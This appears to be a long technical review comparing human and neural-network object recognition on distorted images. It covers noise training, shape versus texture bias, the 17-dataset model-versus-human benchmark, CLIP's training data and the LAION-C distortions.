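Pixelated noise should be easier to remove than cloudy noise. If the noise in each pixel is independent and has standard deviation σ, averaging n pixels reduces it to σ/√n. Averaging a block of 3 by 3 pixels therefore cuts the noise to a third and leaves most of the object intact. Averaging removes little of the cloudy noise, because errors in neighbouring pixels tend to have the same sign. People's results fit this reasoning, but the networks apparently didn't pool information usefully across neighbouring pixels, even though a CNN's filters could in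 principle do so.

Jang and colleagues then trained VGG-19 on noisy images. When they used a single strength of noise, the network improved on noisy images and got worse on clean ones, much as in 2018. Training on a mix of clean and noisy images solved that problem. A network trained on both kinds of noise plus clean images needed less signal than any of the 20 observers, and it now did better with pixelated noise than with cloudy noise, as people do.

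Noise training also brought the network closer to people on individual images. In a second experiment, 20 observers watched each photograph emerge slowly from pixelated noise and pressed a key when they thought they recognised it. The signal they needed for each image correlated at 0.24 with the signal the standard VGG-19 needed, and at 0.53 with the signal the noise-trained version needed. When Jang and colleagues randomly split the observers into two groups, the groups' results correlated at 0.94. The noise-trained network had become more accurate than people, but it still differed considerably from them in which images required more signal.

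Training on only one of the two kinds of noise helped specifically with that kind. But training on pixelated noise also improved accuracy on salt-and-pepper noise, the step that had failed in 2018. Training on cloudy noise improved accuracy on high-pass filtered images but somewhat reduced it on blurred ones. A network trained on both kinds of noise across all 1,000 ImageNet categories also did better than the standard network on 102 photographs of vehicles in bad weather.

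The two studies differ in several ways that might explain the salt-and-pepper result. Jang and colleagues started with a network that already recognised clean photographs, whereas the 2018 networks were trained from scratch. Jang and colleagues also used Gaussian instead of uniform noise, and VGG-19 instead of ResNet-50. Mixing in clean images can't fully explain the difference, because the 2018 network trained on everything except salt-and-pepper noise was also trained on clean images. To identify the cause, an experiment would have to change these factors one at a time.

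In *Noise increases the correspondence between artificial and human vision*, a commentary on Jang and colleagues' study, Thompson (2021) pointed out that a study with two training noises is less suited to testing transfer than one with many distortions. Jang and colleagues also measured transfer against a standard network, which does badly in noise, so a network could improve on it and still fall short of human level. They reported no human accuracy on salt-and-pepper noise or on the bad-weather photographs. Their results weaken the 2018 claim that training on one kind of noise is useless for another, but they don't show that such training closes the robustness gap on unfamiliar distortions.

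### Shape and texture

In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues argued that ImageNet-trained CNNs recognise objects mainly by texture, the fine repeated pattern of a surface such as fur, while people rely mainly on shape. They suggested that this difference explains the networks' fragility. Noise can ruin a texture but leave the outline visible, so a network that depends on texture would fail before a person does.

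They tested this with cue-conflict images. A style-transfer program takes the shapes from one picture and repaints them with the surface patterns of another, for example an airplane with the texture of clocks. An observer who answers "airplane" has followed the shape, and one who answers "clock" has followed the texture. If S is the number of shape answers and T the number of texture answers, then

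shape bias = S ÷ (S + T)

When an image's shape and texture suggested different categories, people mostly chose the shape and CNNs mostly chose the texture. The shape-bias formula can be misleading, however, because it leaves out every image that the observer put in a third category.

| Answers to 100 images | Shape | Texture | Neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 76 | 4 | 20 | 95% |
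| Network A | 20 | 60 | 20 | 25% |
| Network B | 8 | 2 | 90 | 80% |

Network B has a shape bias close to the person's, but it identified the shape in only 8 images. Network A identified the shape in 20 images but has a much lower shape bias. A network that guessed at random among the 16 categories would give shape and texture answers equally often, so its shape bias would be about 50%, the same as that of a network that uses both cues well. It is better to also report shape and texture answers as percentages of all images.

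### Removing one feature at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) challenged the experiment in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They objected that the "texture" in these images also includes colour and pieces of outline. The texture covers the background as well as the object, so a network that adds up evidence from the whole picture receives more evidence for the texture category. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

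The icons could have raised the human score, but they can't explain the networks' preference for texture, because networks don't see them. The textured background is a fairer objection to the networks' results. But people saw the same backgrounds and still chose the shape, so people and networks must weigh the evidence differently in some way.

Burgert and colleagues also pointed out that a network can prefer a cue without needing it. It might follow texture when the two cues conflict, yet still recognise an object perfectly well when the texture is gone. They therefore weakened one feature at a time and measured the remaining accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original images. Twenty people saw 800 images for 200 milliseconds each, followed by a noise mask, and chose from written category names. No one saw two versions of the same image.

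Burgert and colleagues weakened texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges. They disrupted overall shape by cutting the image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces. A 6 by 6 grid also disrupted local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy after the texture filter and 83% after the 3 by 3 shuffle, but only 28% after the 6 by 6 shuffle. People kept 76% of theirs after the 6 by 6 shuffle. Burgert and colleagues concluded that CNNs depend mainly on local shape.

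The fine shuffle is good evidence that the network doesn't rely on texture alone. Each piece is about 37 pixels wide, large enough to contain plenty of fur or feathers. If the network needed only texture, shuffling the pieces should have had little effect on its performance.

The comparison between shape and texture is less convincing because the alterations were not equally strong. In the paper's check on a similar set of images, the bilateral filter left 52% of the measured texture, while the fine shuffle left only 18% of the measured shape. The network may have kept 80% of its accuracy partly because half the texture remained. Gaussian blur would have left only 35% of the texture, but it also cuts the shape measure to 66%. The two measures are also in different units, so even equal percentages wouldn't guarantee a fair comparison.

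The 80% figure could also be inflated because Burgert and colleagues mostly chose photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified with the highest confidence. Such photographs probably contain several strong cues, so losing one does less harm than it would in an ordinary photograph. This makes the drop to 28% under the fine shuffle more striking, since it happened even with the network's easiest images.

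That collapse may have more than one cause. Shuffling creates straight edges between mismatched pieces, unlike anything in ordinary photographs. The 2018 experiments had already shown that CNNs cope badly with unfamiliar changes, including noise that leaves an object's outline clear to people. A low score after shuffling could reflect that general weakness as well as a need for local shape. A ResNet-50 with a more modern training recipe kept 62%, perhaps because it had learned to use other features or perhaps because it tolerates strange images better.

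Burgert and colleagues' results make it hard to argue that these CNNs use little besides texture. But none of their altered images sets texture against shape, so they haven't shown that the networks would stop classifying by texture when the two conflict. It is also unclear how much of the robustness gap either feature explains. The 2018 study described a stronger shape bias as a promising route to noise robustness, but Burgert and colleagues cite later work suggesting that training on images with swapped textures can improve robustness independently of shape bias.

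## Seventeen datasets compared across 52 models

In the years after the first laboratory comparisons, some vision models learned without category labels, others used transformers instead of convolutions, and a few trained on hundreds of millions of images. Geirhos and colleagues compared 52 models with human observers on 17 sets of altered images to find out whether these changes had narrowed the robustness gap. The best models were more accurate than people on 12 of the sets and less accurate on the other five.

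### The images and the models

Twelve of the sets use the distortions from the 2018 experiments. Nine of these come at several strengths or angles. The other three, greyscale, false colour (every colour switched to its opposite) and power equalisation, have only a normal and an altered version. The remaining five sets each make a single fixed change:

- sketches, which are drawings of ImageNet categories
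- stylized images, in which the style of a painting replaces the photograph's own texture
- edge images, which keep only the lines
- silhouettes
- cue-conflict images

| Image sets | Observers per set | Trials per observer |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale, contrast, high-pass, low-pass (blur), rotation, uniform noise, eidolon I, II and III | 4 | 1,280 |
| Phase noise, power equalisation, false colour | 4 | 1,120 |
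| Sketches | 7 | 800 |
| Stylized images | 5 | 800 |
| Edges, silhouettes | 10 | 160 |
| Cue conflict | 10 | 1,280 |

The total is 85,120 trials from 90 observers. Of these, 16,000 trials, on edges, silhouettes and cue-conflict images, came from earlier experiments.

The next table groups the models and gives their average accuracy over the 17 sets.

| Group | Models | Training images | Average accuracy |
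|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised CNNs | 24 | 1.3 million | 40.1–62.1% |
| Self-supervised CNNs | 8 | 1.3 million | 46.8–67.7% |
| Adversarially trained CNNs | 5 | 1.3 million | 50.1–55.1% |
| Vision transformers | 3 | 1.3 million | 57.9–70.6% |
| Vision transformers | 2 | 14 million | 66.9% and 73.3% |
| BiT-M | 6 | 14 million | 65.4–69.4% |
| Noisy Student | 1 | 300 million | 82.9% |
| CLIP | 1 | 400 million | 70.8% |
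| SWSL | 2 | 940 million | 67.7% and 69.8% |

BiT-M (Big Transfer) and SWSL (semi-weakly supervised learning) are CNNs of a conventional design, trained on much more data than usual. Noisy Student is also a CNN. For Noisy Student, a teacher network labelled 300 million images, and a student network learned from those labels on randomly altered images.

Geirhos and colleagues plotted the human average without printing its value. They report that the best vision transformer, ViT-L with 14 million training images, exceeded it, so the human average must be below that model's 73.3%. Noisy Student beat the human average by a wide margin, though the participants saw each image for only 200 milliseconds.

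Every set has the same weight in the average, however many levels it has. After the exclusions, the contrast set has five levels, so each makes up about 1.2% of the total, while the single greyscale level makes up 5.9%. Greyscale, false colour and power equalisation therefore have a lot of influence, although people had little or no lead over CNNs on any of them in 2018. Weighting every level equally would reduce that influence, but also that of sketches, edges and silhouettes, where people do well. The average depends on this choice, so a lead of a point or two over people means little.

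### A score for closeness to people

A model can differ from people by being more accurate as well as by being less accurate. Geirhos and colleagues used a measure called accuracy difference to capture both:

A(m) = (1/|D|) Σ_d (1/|H_d|) Σ_h (1/|C_d|) Σ_c [acc_d,c(h) − acc_d,c(m)]²

Here m is the model, D the collection of image sets, H_d the observers who saw set d, and C_d the levels of that set. The formula squares the difference in accuracy between the model and one observer at one level, then averages the squares over levels, observers and sets. Lower values mean the model's accuracy is closer to people's.

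The measure squares the difference, so it penalises a model 10 points above people as much as one 10 points below. In the following example, every observer gets 70% right at each of two distortion levels.

| Invented example | Level 1 | Level 2 | Average accuracy | Accuracy difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70% | 70% | 70% | |
| Model P | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.01 |
| Model Q | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.01 |
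| Model R | 90% | 50% | 70% | 0.04 |

P and Q have the same score, although P makes half as many errors. R matches the human average exactly but has the worst score of the three because it is 20 points off at each level. The measure is useful for finding models whose strengths and weaknesses resemble those of people, but it is a poor guide to which model is more robust.

Real observers also differ from one another, so no model can reach zero. If ā is the average human accuracy at some level, the penalty there splits into two parts:

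average of [acc(h) − acc(m)]² = [ā − acc(m)]² + variance among observers

The second part is the same for every model, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

The ranking of models depends on the measure. Noisy Student was the most accurate of the 52 models, but its accuracy difference of 0.040 was the same as that of a BiT-M model 15 percentage points less accurate. CLIP had the lowest accuracy difference, 0.023, and a standard ResNet-50 scored 0.087. The square roots of these values give the typical gap in accuracy between a model and an individual observer, which was about 15 percentage points for CLIP, 20 for Noisy Student and almost 30 for ResNet-50.

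### Learning without labels

Most of the eight self-supervised models did no better than ordinary CNNs, although self-supervised learning had looked promising because people also learn to recognise objects without millions of labelled examples. A supervised ResNet-50 averaged 55.9%. MoCoV2 and InfoMin, which have the same architecture, both averaged 57.1%, while MoCo, PIRL and InsDis scored between 46.8% and 50.2%.

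The exception was SimCLR, a contrastive method that Geirhos and colleagues tested at three network widths. The narrowest version averaged 59.6%, the middle one 64.4% and the widest 67.7%. The best supervised CNN trained on ImageNet, DenseNet-201, reached 62.1%. SimCLR did particularly well on uniform noise, low contrast and high-pass images.

SimCLR differs from standard training both in using no labels and in its augmentation, which randomly crops, flips, recolours and blurs each training photograph. To separate the two explanations, Geirhos and colleagues obtained supervised networks trained with the same augmentation, at the standard width and at four times that width. These networks were as robust to the distortions as SimCLR, so the advantage came from the augmentation and not from learning without labels.

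This control is some of the strongest evidence in the study because it matches the networks on width and augmentation and changes only the learning method. It also fits part of the 2018 results, in which training on blurred images helped at low contrast. That training didn't help with uniform noise, whereas SimCLR did improve there. The control doesn't show which of SimCLR's augmentations was responsible.

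### Adversarial training

Adversarial training protects a network against tiny image changes designed to cause errors. For each training photograph, the program searches for a small change that makes the network misclassify it, then trains the network to classify the changed photograph correctly. A limit called ε sets how large the change can be. Some researchers hoped this would also make networks see more like people do.

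Geirhos and colleagues tested five ResNet-50s with different limits:

| ε | 0 (no adversarial training) | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 54.5% | 55.1% | 54.7% | 53.0% | 50.1% |

They concluded that stronger adversarial training makes a network more vulnerable to random distortions. The most striking case was a quarter turn, which cut accuracy by 50%. On average, though, the strongest setting lowered accuracy by only 4.4 points, and the two mildest made almost no difference. The network with ε = 0 scored 1.4 points lower than the standard ResNet-50 from another source, though neither had adversarial training. Differences of about a point may therefore come from other details of the training.

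Adversarial training did increase shape bias, and the networks with the largest ε had the most. So a network can rely more on shape and still become less accurate on distorted images. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) reports a similar result for a ResNet-50 trained on images with random amounts of noise. Its shape bias rose from 21% to 57%, but its average accuracy on the 17 datasets rose only from 56% to 57%. When noise was also added to the test images, shape bias rose further, to 78%, and accuracy fell to 43%. These results count against the idea that a stronger shape bias is enough to make CNNs robust.

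### Transformers and more data

Geirhos and colleagues list three of the vision transformers as trained on ImageNet alone. The smallest, ViT-S, averaged 57.9%, a lower score than six of the 24 supervised CNNs. ViT-B (65.8%) and ViT-L (70.6%) beat all 24. Transformers therefore seem to have an advantage with equal data, but this comparison is not as well controlled as the SimCLR one, because the models came ready-made from public code libraries and differ in size and training recipe as well as architecture.

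Model size seems to matter a great deal. Moving from ViT-S to ViT-L added 12.7 points without any additional images. Pre-training on 14 million images added only 1.1 points for ViT-B and 2.7 for ViT-L, although that was enough for ViT-L to pass the human average.

Extra data helped CNNs much more. The SWSL version of ResNet-50, trained on 940 million images, averaged 67.7%, compared with 55.9% for the standard version. The table shows the averages for all 52 models, calculated from the study's scores, with CLIP counted as a transformer.

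| Average accuracy | ImageNet only | More than ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| CNNs | 54.0% (37 models) | 69.7% (9 models) |
| Vision transformers | 64.8% (3 models) | 70.3% (3 models) |

Transformers lead by almost 11 points in the first column and by less than one point in the second. Geirhos and colleagues found the same pattern with a regression, a statistical model that estimates how much each factor contributes to accuracy. Data size had a highly significant effect overall. Architecture had no significant effect of its own, but it interacted significantly with data size, meaning the effect of one depends on the other.

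The table probably exaggerates the effect of extra data. The 37 CNNs in the first column include small or old networks such as SqueezeNet and AlexNet, while those in the second are all fairly large. Six of the nine CNNs with extra data are versions of one design, BiT-M, so they aren't really independent evidence, but the regression treats them as if they were. Comparing ResNet-50s avoids most of these problems and gives a gain of about 12 points for SWSL and 9.5 for the smallest BiT-M model, whose design is only slightly different.

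The number of images can't fully explain the results either. SWSL used 67 times as many images as BiT-M, but its ResNet-50 was only 2.3 points better than the smallest BiT-M model. Noisy Student beat the better SWSL model by 13 points with less than a third of the images. It used a different, very large CNN and also trained on randomly altered images, which the SimCLR control suggests could help.

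In *Do machines see like humans?*, an article for a general audience, Geirhos (2022) wrote that the amount of training data had mattered more than the type of model, contrary to what the researchers had expected. He argued that machine vision might gain more from large datasets than from imitating the brain, just as aircraft succeeded once engineers understood the principles of flight and stopped copying the flapping wings of birds.

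The study supports the first claim better than the second. It tested biologically inspired learning mainly through self-supervision, and all eight self-supervised models were trained on ImageNet alone. None of the 52 models was designed to imitate the brain's feedback connections. The results show that a model can do well without biologically inspired features, but not whether those features would help a model that also had plenty of data.

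### Taking CLIP apart

CLIP trained on more images than an ordinary ResNet-50, learned from captions instead of category labels, and used a different training objective and a transformer architecture. Geirhos and colleagues tried to find out which of these differences explained its results.

They first tested whether better labels explained CLIP's robustness, since about 6% of ImageNet's validation labels are wrong. They used CLIP to relabel all 1.3 million ImageNet training images and trained two ResNet-50s from scratch. One learned from CLIP's single best guess for each image, and the other from the probabilities CLIP gave to all the categories. Neither was noticeably more robust than a standard ResNet-50.

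The two networks were 63.5% and 64.6% accurate on the original ImageNet validation labels. The experiment makes it unlikely that wrong labels in ImageNet are what limits CNNs. It is weaker evidence about captions, because they can describe colours, backgrounds and actions as well as name an object, and relabelling ImageNet with its existing categories doesn't add that information.

OpenAI also trained a version of CLIP with a ResNet-50 in place of the transformer. It did poorly on nearly every distortion except high-pass filtering, so CLIP's training objective, matching images with captions, isn't enough to make a network robust. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the transformer doesn't explain everything either, and that CLIP benefits from the combination of architecture and objective.

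That conclusion is plausible, but the experiments don't settle it. A clearer test would be to train the same transformer on CLIP's images with ordinary category labels, which would show how much the captions add. The researchers also doubted that the amount of data explains CLIP's results, because Noisy Student had a similar amount and its errors were less like those of humans. That argument applies to which images a model gets wrong, not to how many. Noisy Student was more accurate than CLIP, so the comparison gives no reason to rule out the amount of data as a cause of CLIP's accuracy.

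CLIP's score also depends heavily on how the user describes the categories. The usual method combines 80 phrasings per category. When Jaini and colleagues used only one, "A bad photo of a" followed by the category name, CLIP's average accuracy fell from 70.8% to 55.0%, slightly below that of an ordinary ResNet-50, and its accuracy difference rose from 0.023 to 0.054. The change in wording affected CLIP's score more than training on 940 million images affected ResNet-50's, even though the CLIP network stayed the same.

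### Where people were still ahead

By 2021, the best models had overtaken people on every distortion where people had a large lead in 2018, except blur.

| People more accurate | Best models more accurate |
|---|---|
| Sketches | Stylized images |
| Silhouettes | Greyscale and false colour |
| Edges | Low contrast |
| Cue conflict | High-pass filtering |
| Low-pass filtering (blur) | Phase noise and power equalisation |
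| | Rotation |
| | Eidolon I, II and III |
| | Uniform noise |

Sketches, silhouettes, edges and blurred images have little or no fine surface detail, and in cue-conflict images the surface texture matches the wrong category. High-pass images, which contain only fine detail, are on the models' side of the table. This is consistent with networks depending more than people do on fine detail. Stylized images fit less well, since they also lack the object's normal texture. The reason may be that a painting's style is merely unhelpful, while the texture in a cue-conflict image matches a specific wrong answer.

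Cue conflict is also an odd test of accuracy, because each image contains two categories and the score has to treat one of them as correct. People nearly always choose the shape, so they can only be ahead on this set if shape is the correct answer. A model that reliably identifies the texture then gets a low score even though it has recognised something in the picture. People's lead on sketches is better evidence of superior recognition, because a sketch of a dog doesn't contain a second category.

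The sketch set has 800 images, but the silhouette and edge sets have only 160 each, which is enough to detect a large gap but not to measure a small one precisely.

A 2026 analysis by Xu and colleagues also found a human advantage on blur. It compared 31 models, including CNNs, vision transformers and image-text models such as CLIP, with the original observers on 14 of the 17 sets. The models were usually more accurate than people on the mildest distortions, but people were often ahead when blur was strong. CNNs had particular trouble with blur, while two newer transformer-based designs, Swin and MaxViT, performed well under high-pass filtering. Human accuracy also varied less across types of distortion, so a model with the same average accuracy as people may do much worse than they do on some distortions.

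### Later models on the same images

The largest model with published scores on all 17 sets is ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters. It trained on about 4 billion images, and its developers then fine-tuned three versions on ImageNet at different image sizes. The leaderboard of *modelvshuman* and the tables by Jaini and colleagues give these results:

| Version of ViT-22B | Average accuracy | Accuracy difference |
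|---|---|---|
| 224 pixels | 83.7% | 0.030 |
| 384 pixels | 79.8% | 0.018 |
| 560 pixels | 63.9% | 0.022 |

*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reported the best results so far on every measure in the benchmark, but no single version of the model achieved them all. The 224-pixel version was the most accurate, and the 384-pixel version had the smallest accuracy difference. The 560-pixel version was almost 20 points less accurate than the 224-pixel version, perhaps because the test images are only 224 pixels wide and have to be enlarged considerably. It still had a smaller accuracy difference from people than the 224-pixel version, which again shows that a more accurate model doesn't necessarily score better on this measure.

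The 224-pixel version was only 0.8 points more accurate than Noisy Student, which had trained on less than a tenth as many images. Both are far more accurate than people on average, so further gains in the average would be little help in identifying the remaining weaknesses. Scores on the five datasets where people led in 2021 would be more informative.

Jaini and colleagues turned image generators into classifiers, and the best, Imagen, averaged 70.6%. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) used the cue-conflict images to test models that answer questions about pictures in words. A version of InstructBLIP had a shape bias of 68.2%, compared with about 96% for people. GPT-4V had one of the lowest shape biases in the study, and models with larger language components weren't consistently more shape-biased. The cue-conflict images are only one of the 17 sets, so these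 results don't show how robust such models are to noise or blur.

Evidence on newer self-supervised models is much thinner. *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need* (2021) trained networks on different amounts of natural video, which is closer to what people see than a collection of photographs. Networks trained with DINO, a self-supervised method, got roughly 21% to 28% right on the 17 datasets, well above chance but far below the eight models in the main study. The comparison is unequal because the video-trained networks learned the categories from only a small number of labelled images.

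DINOv2, a successor trained on 142 million images, would be a better test of self-supervision with large amounts of data, as would a large masked autoencoder, a network that learns by filling in hidden parts of images. But the self-supervised models in *modelvshuman* are still the eight from 2021, and neither Jaini and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues tested either model. So far, the finding that self-supervised models are no more robust than supervised ones applies only to contrastive models trained on ImageNet.

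Most of these comparisons, like the 2021 study, are also weakened by using models that differ in many ways at once. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, avoided this by training 11 versions of one network. They kept the architecture, size and data the same and varied only the balance between learning to classify images and learning to model what images look like. They reported that mixtures of the two objectives still generalised well to distorted images. Their main comparison with people on these images used error consistency instead of accuracy, but varying one factor at a time could also test how data size or architecture affects the robustness gap.

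Models trained on web images may have already seen distortions like those in the 17 datasets, so their high scores may not reflect robustness to unfamiliar distortions. *LAION-C* (2025) therefore introduced new ones.

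## Distortions that web-trained models are unlikely to have seen

Noisy, blurred and heavily compressed photographs are rare in ImageNet but common on the web. In *LAION-C*, Fanfei Li and colleagues searched for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related words in LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images used to train open versions of CLIP. They easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage.

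A web-scale model with a high ImageNet-C score might therefore handle distortions well in general, or it might just have been trained on images with the same kinds of distortion.

### Does familiarity explain CLIP's accuracy?

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) studied this problem with unusual kinds of picture instead of distortions. One test set, ImageNet-Sketch, contains black-and-white sketches of ImageNet's categories. LAION-400M had near-duplicates of 3.1% of these sketches, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified up to 69% of the duplicated sketches, but only 35% of those with no similar image in LAION-400M.

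That difference could have another cause, since common objects may be both easier to recognise and more often drawn. The researchers therefore removed the similar images and trained CLIP again. Let s(t, x) be the similarity between a test image t and a training image x, measured as the cosine of the angle between their feature vectors in an existing CLIP model. For every sketch t, they deleted each web image x for which

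s(t, x) > max s(t, z), where z ranges over ImageNet's training images

Web images were removed from CLIP's training data if they were more similar to a test sketch than the most similar ImageNet photograph was. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images and lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 50.2% to 44.8%. CLIP kept most of its advantage, since the usual trend for ImageNet-trained models predicts only about 14% for a model with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs.

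But the rule deleted only images that closely resembled a particular test sketch. Millions of other drawings stayed in the training data, so CLIP could still learn what drawings look like. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) found that at least 6.4% of the images in the most thoroughly pruned version of the 2023 training data were still "renditions", meaning drawings, paintings or similar depictions.

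They then removed renditions from the training photographs entirely. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand and used them to train programs that separated photographs from renditions and discarded doubtful images. This left separate sets of 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which mixed the two. The table compares CLIP models trained on equal numbers of images.

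| 57 million training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web sample | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

When CLIP was trained without renditions, it lost more than half of its accuracy on them but none on photographs. Adding renditions alone restored the accuracy (third row), which suggests that the loss didn't come from the other differences between a random web sample and a pure photograph collection, such as collages and pictures of text. The proportional loss stayed about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, although CLIP's original training set is several times larger than the largest of these.

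The two studies are compatible. CLIP needs many drawings in its training data, but not a close match for each test sketch.

Neither study shows that the same is true of noise or blur. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect their result to extend to other kinds of image, but expect some kinds to be hard to define. Photographs come with every degree of blur, for instance, so there is no obvious point at which one counts as blurred. The best evidence on noise still comes from laboratory work with smaller networks, in which training on a distortion greatly raised accuracy on that distortion.

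Even familiar distortions can reduce a model's performance. JPEG files are very common on the web. *Understanding the Vulnerability of CLIP to Image Compression* (2023) nevertheless reports that, for every OpenAI image encoder tested, CLIP's precision on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, fell as JPEG compression became stronger. The experiment had no comparison model trained only on uncompressed images, so it can't show how much worse CLIP would have done without seeing JPEGs in training.

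### The six LAION-C distortions

Li and colleagues tried to get around the problem by inventing distortions that rarely occur online. They took 273 photographs for each of 16 categories from ImageNet's validation set and applied six distortions at five levels, producing 131,040 images. About half of the categories, including fish, fruit, snakes and tools, were not in the earlier 16-class task. They checked by hand that no photograph showed objects from two categories.

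| Distortion | What it does to the photograph | From weakest to strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each part with a small picture of similar average colour | Tiles 4 to 28 pixels wide |
| Vertical Lines | Redraws the image as short coloured lines that follow nearby edges | 224 to 60 columns |
| Glitched | Shifts rectangular regions sideways and moves the colour channels out of line | 4 to 20 regions |
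| Luminance Checkerboard | Changes the brightness of the squares in a 14 by 14 grid | Up to 50, then 150 to 255, on a 255-step scale |
| Geometric Shapes | Covers the image with squares, circles and stars | 150 to 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | Covers the image with 16-by-16-pixel patches of other photographs | 100 to 1,200 patches |

One passage in *LAION-C* describes the Mosaic numbers as tiles per side, but they must be tile widths. Otherwise the strongest level would have the most tiles, preserve the most of the original image, and be the easiest.

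Each distortion targets a different visual ability. Mosaic and Stickers images contain misleading pictures, so an observer has to look at the whole image. Vertical Lines and Glitched destroy texture. Geometric Shapes tests amodal completion, the ability to perceive a partly hidden object as whole, which even infants have.

The observers were 19 university students. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds, compared with 200 milliseconds in the earlier Tübingen experiments, and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They practised on 45 clean images and 45 distorted ones, but the main test used different distortions.

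Each of the 19 observers then did 600 trials, for a total of 11,400. Each observer's trials were split into two sets of 300, with a single distortion in each set, so about six people saw any one distortion.

Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models and published the accuracy of 16 of them on each distortion. They also tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models that take both text and images, on 48,000 of the pictures. They listed the 16 categories in the prompt, with examples of each, and told the models to give a best guess when unsure.

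### How new the distortions are

Li and colleagues give three arguments that LAION-C is further from web data than ImageNet-C is. One is that the search of LAION-400M found many images resembling ImageNet-C's, but they don't report a similar search for their own distortions. Photographic mosaics and glitch art are established art forms, and the program that made the Glitched images was based on publicly available glitch software, so LAION-400M probably contains some examples of each.

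Li and colleagues also argue that LAION-C is harder than ImageNet-C. For a fair comparison, they used a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 categories. Average model accuracy on it stayed above or close to 60% even at the strongest distortion level, but dropped much more steeply on LAION-C. LAION-C could be harder because its distortions are unfamiliar to the models or because they remove the information needed to recognize the object. Human scores on both sets would help to separate these explanations, but Li and colleagues collected them only for LAION-C.

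The third argument uses the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far apart two collections of images are. A network turns each image into a list of features. The calculation then summarises each collection by the mean μ and covariance Σ of its features:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

The first term grows when the average images differ, and the second grows when the features vary in different ways. With features from a vision transformer trained by CLIP's method, the distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

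This is the most direct of the three arguments, but FID compares whole collections, so it reveals little about rare images. If one in every 10,000 pictures in LAION-400M were glitch art, the distance would hardly change, yet a model would have 40,000 examples to learn from. The paper also doesn't give the distance for the undistorted photographs, which would show how much of the 70 comes from the distortions rather than the choice of categories.

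For these reasons, web-scale models have probably seen far fewer images like these than images with noise or blur, though they may have seen some.

ImageNet-C scores are still informative. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, the two benchmarks' rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.66, so the same model did better on both in roughly 83% of pairs. If high ImageNet-C scores came only from training on its particular corruptions, they shouldn't predict accuracy on mosaics and stickers this well.

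### Whether the images can be recognised at all

To find out whether the distortions left enough information to identify the object, Li and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-H, a large vision transformer, on more than 336,000 ImageNet training images with the same six distortions.

| ViT-H accuracy | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical Lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
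| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric Shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |

Most of the images are therefore solvable in principle. At the strongest level of Vertical Lines, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 19.4% to 90.0%. The fine-tuned network recognised only 47.7% of the strongest Mosaic images. At the strongest level of Stickers, its accuracy was 14.3%, not far above chance, so those images probably contain little usable information.

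The experiment shows what a network can extract from the images after training on the exact distortions. Li and colleagues suspect that the network relied on features people don't use, so its scores don't show how well people could do, even with practice. The result also shows how much exposure to the distortions could inflate a LAION-C score, since accuracy on Stickers rose by 43 points while accuracy on clean images stayed almost perfect.

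### Accuracy by distortion

The next table compares the observers with the best of the 16 vision models on each distortion, averaged over the five levels.

| Distortion | Average observer | Best observer | Best vision model | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% | 42.8% | 34.9% |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 37.0% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% | 65.1% | 46.2% |
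| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% | 80.1% | 84.4% |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 54.2% | 60.9% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 36.5% | 38.1% |
| Mean | 47.0% | 55.2% | 67.5% | 54.1% | 50.2% |

The best vision models were far ahead of people on Luminance Checkerboard, Geometric Shapes and Stickers, and close to the best observers on the other three distortions. The 67.5% in the last row comes from a single model, EVA-G, a very large vision transformer. The 55.2% for the best observer is the mean of six best scores, one per distortion, because nobody saw all six distortions.

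Seven of the 16 models beat the average observer's 47.0%, two of them by less than a percentage point. The six CNNs trained only on ImageNet scored between 19.2% and 33.2%, so the robustness gap that earlier studies found for such networks persists on these images. GPT-4o and Gemini beat the average observer overall, but only because of the last three distortions. Both were behind on Mosaic and Glitched, and Gemini was also behind on Vertical Lines.

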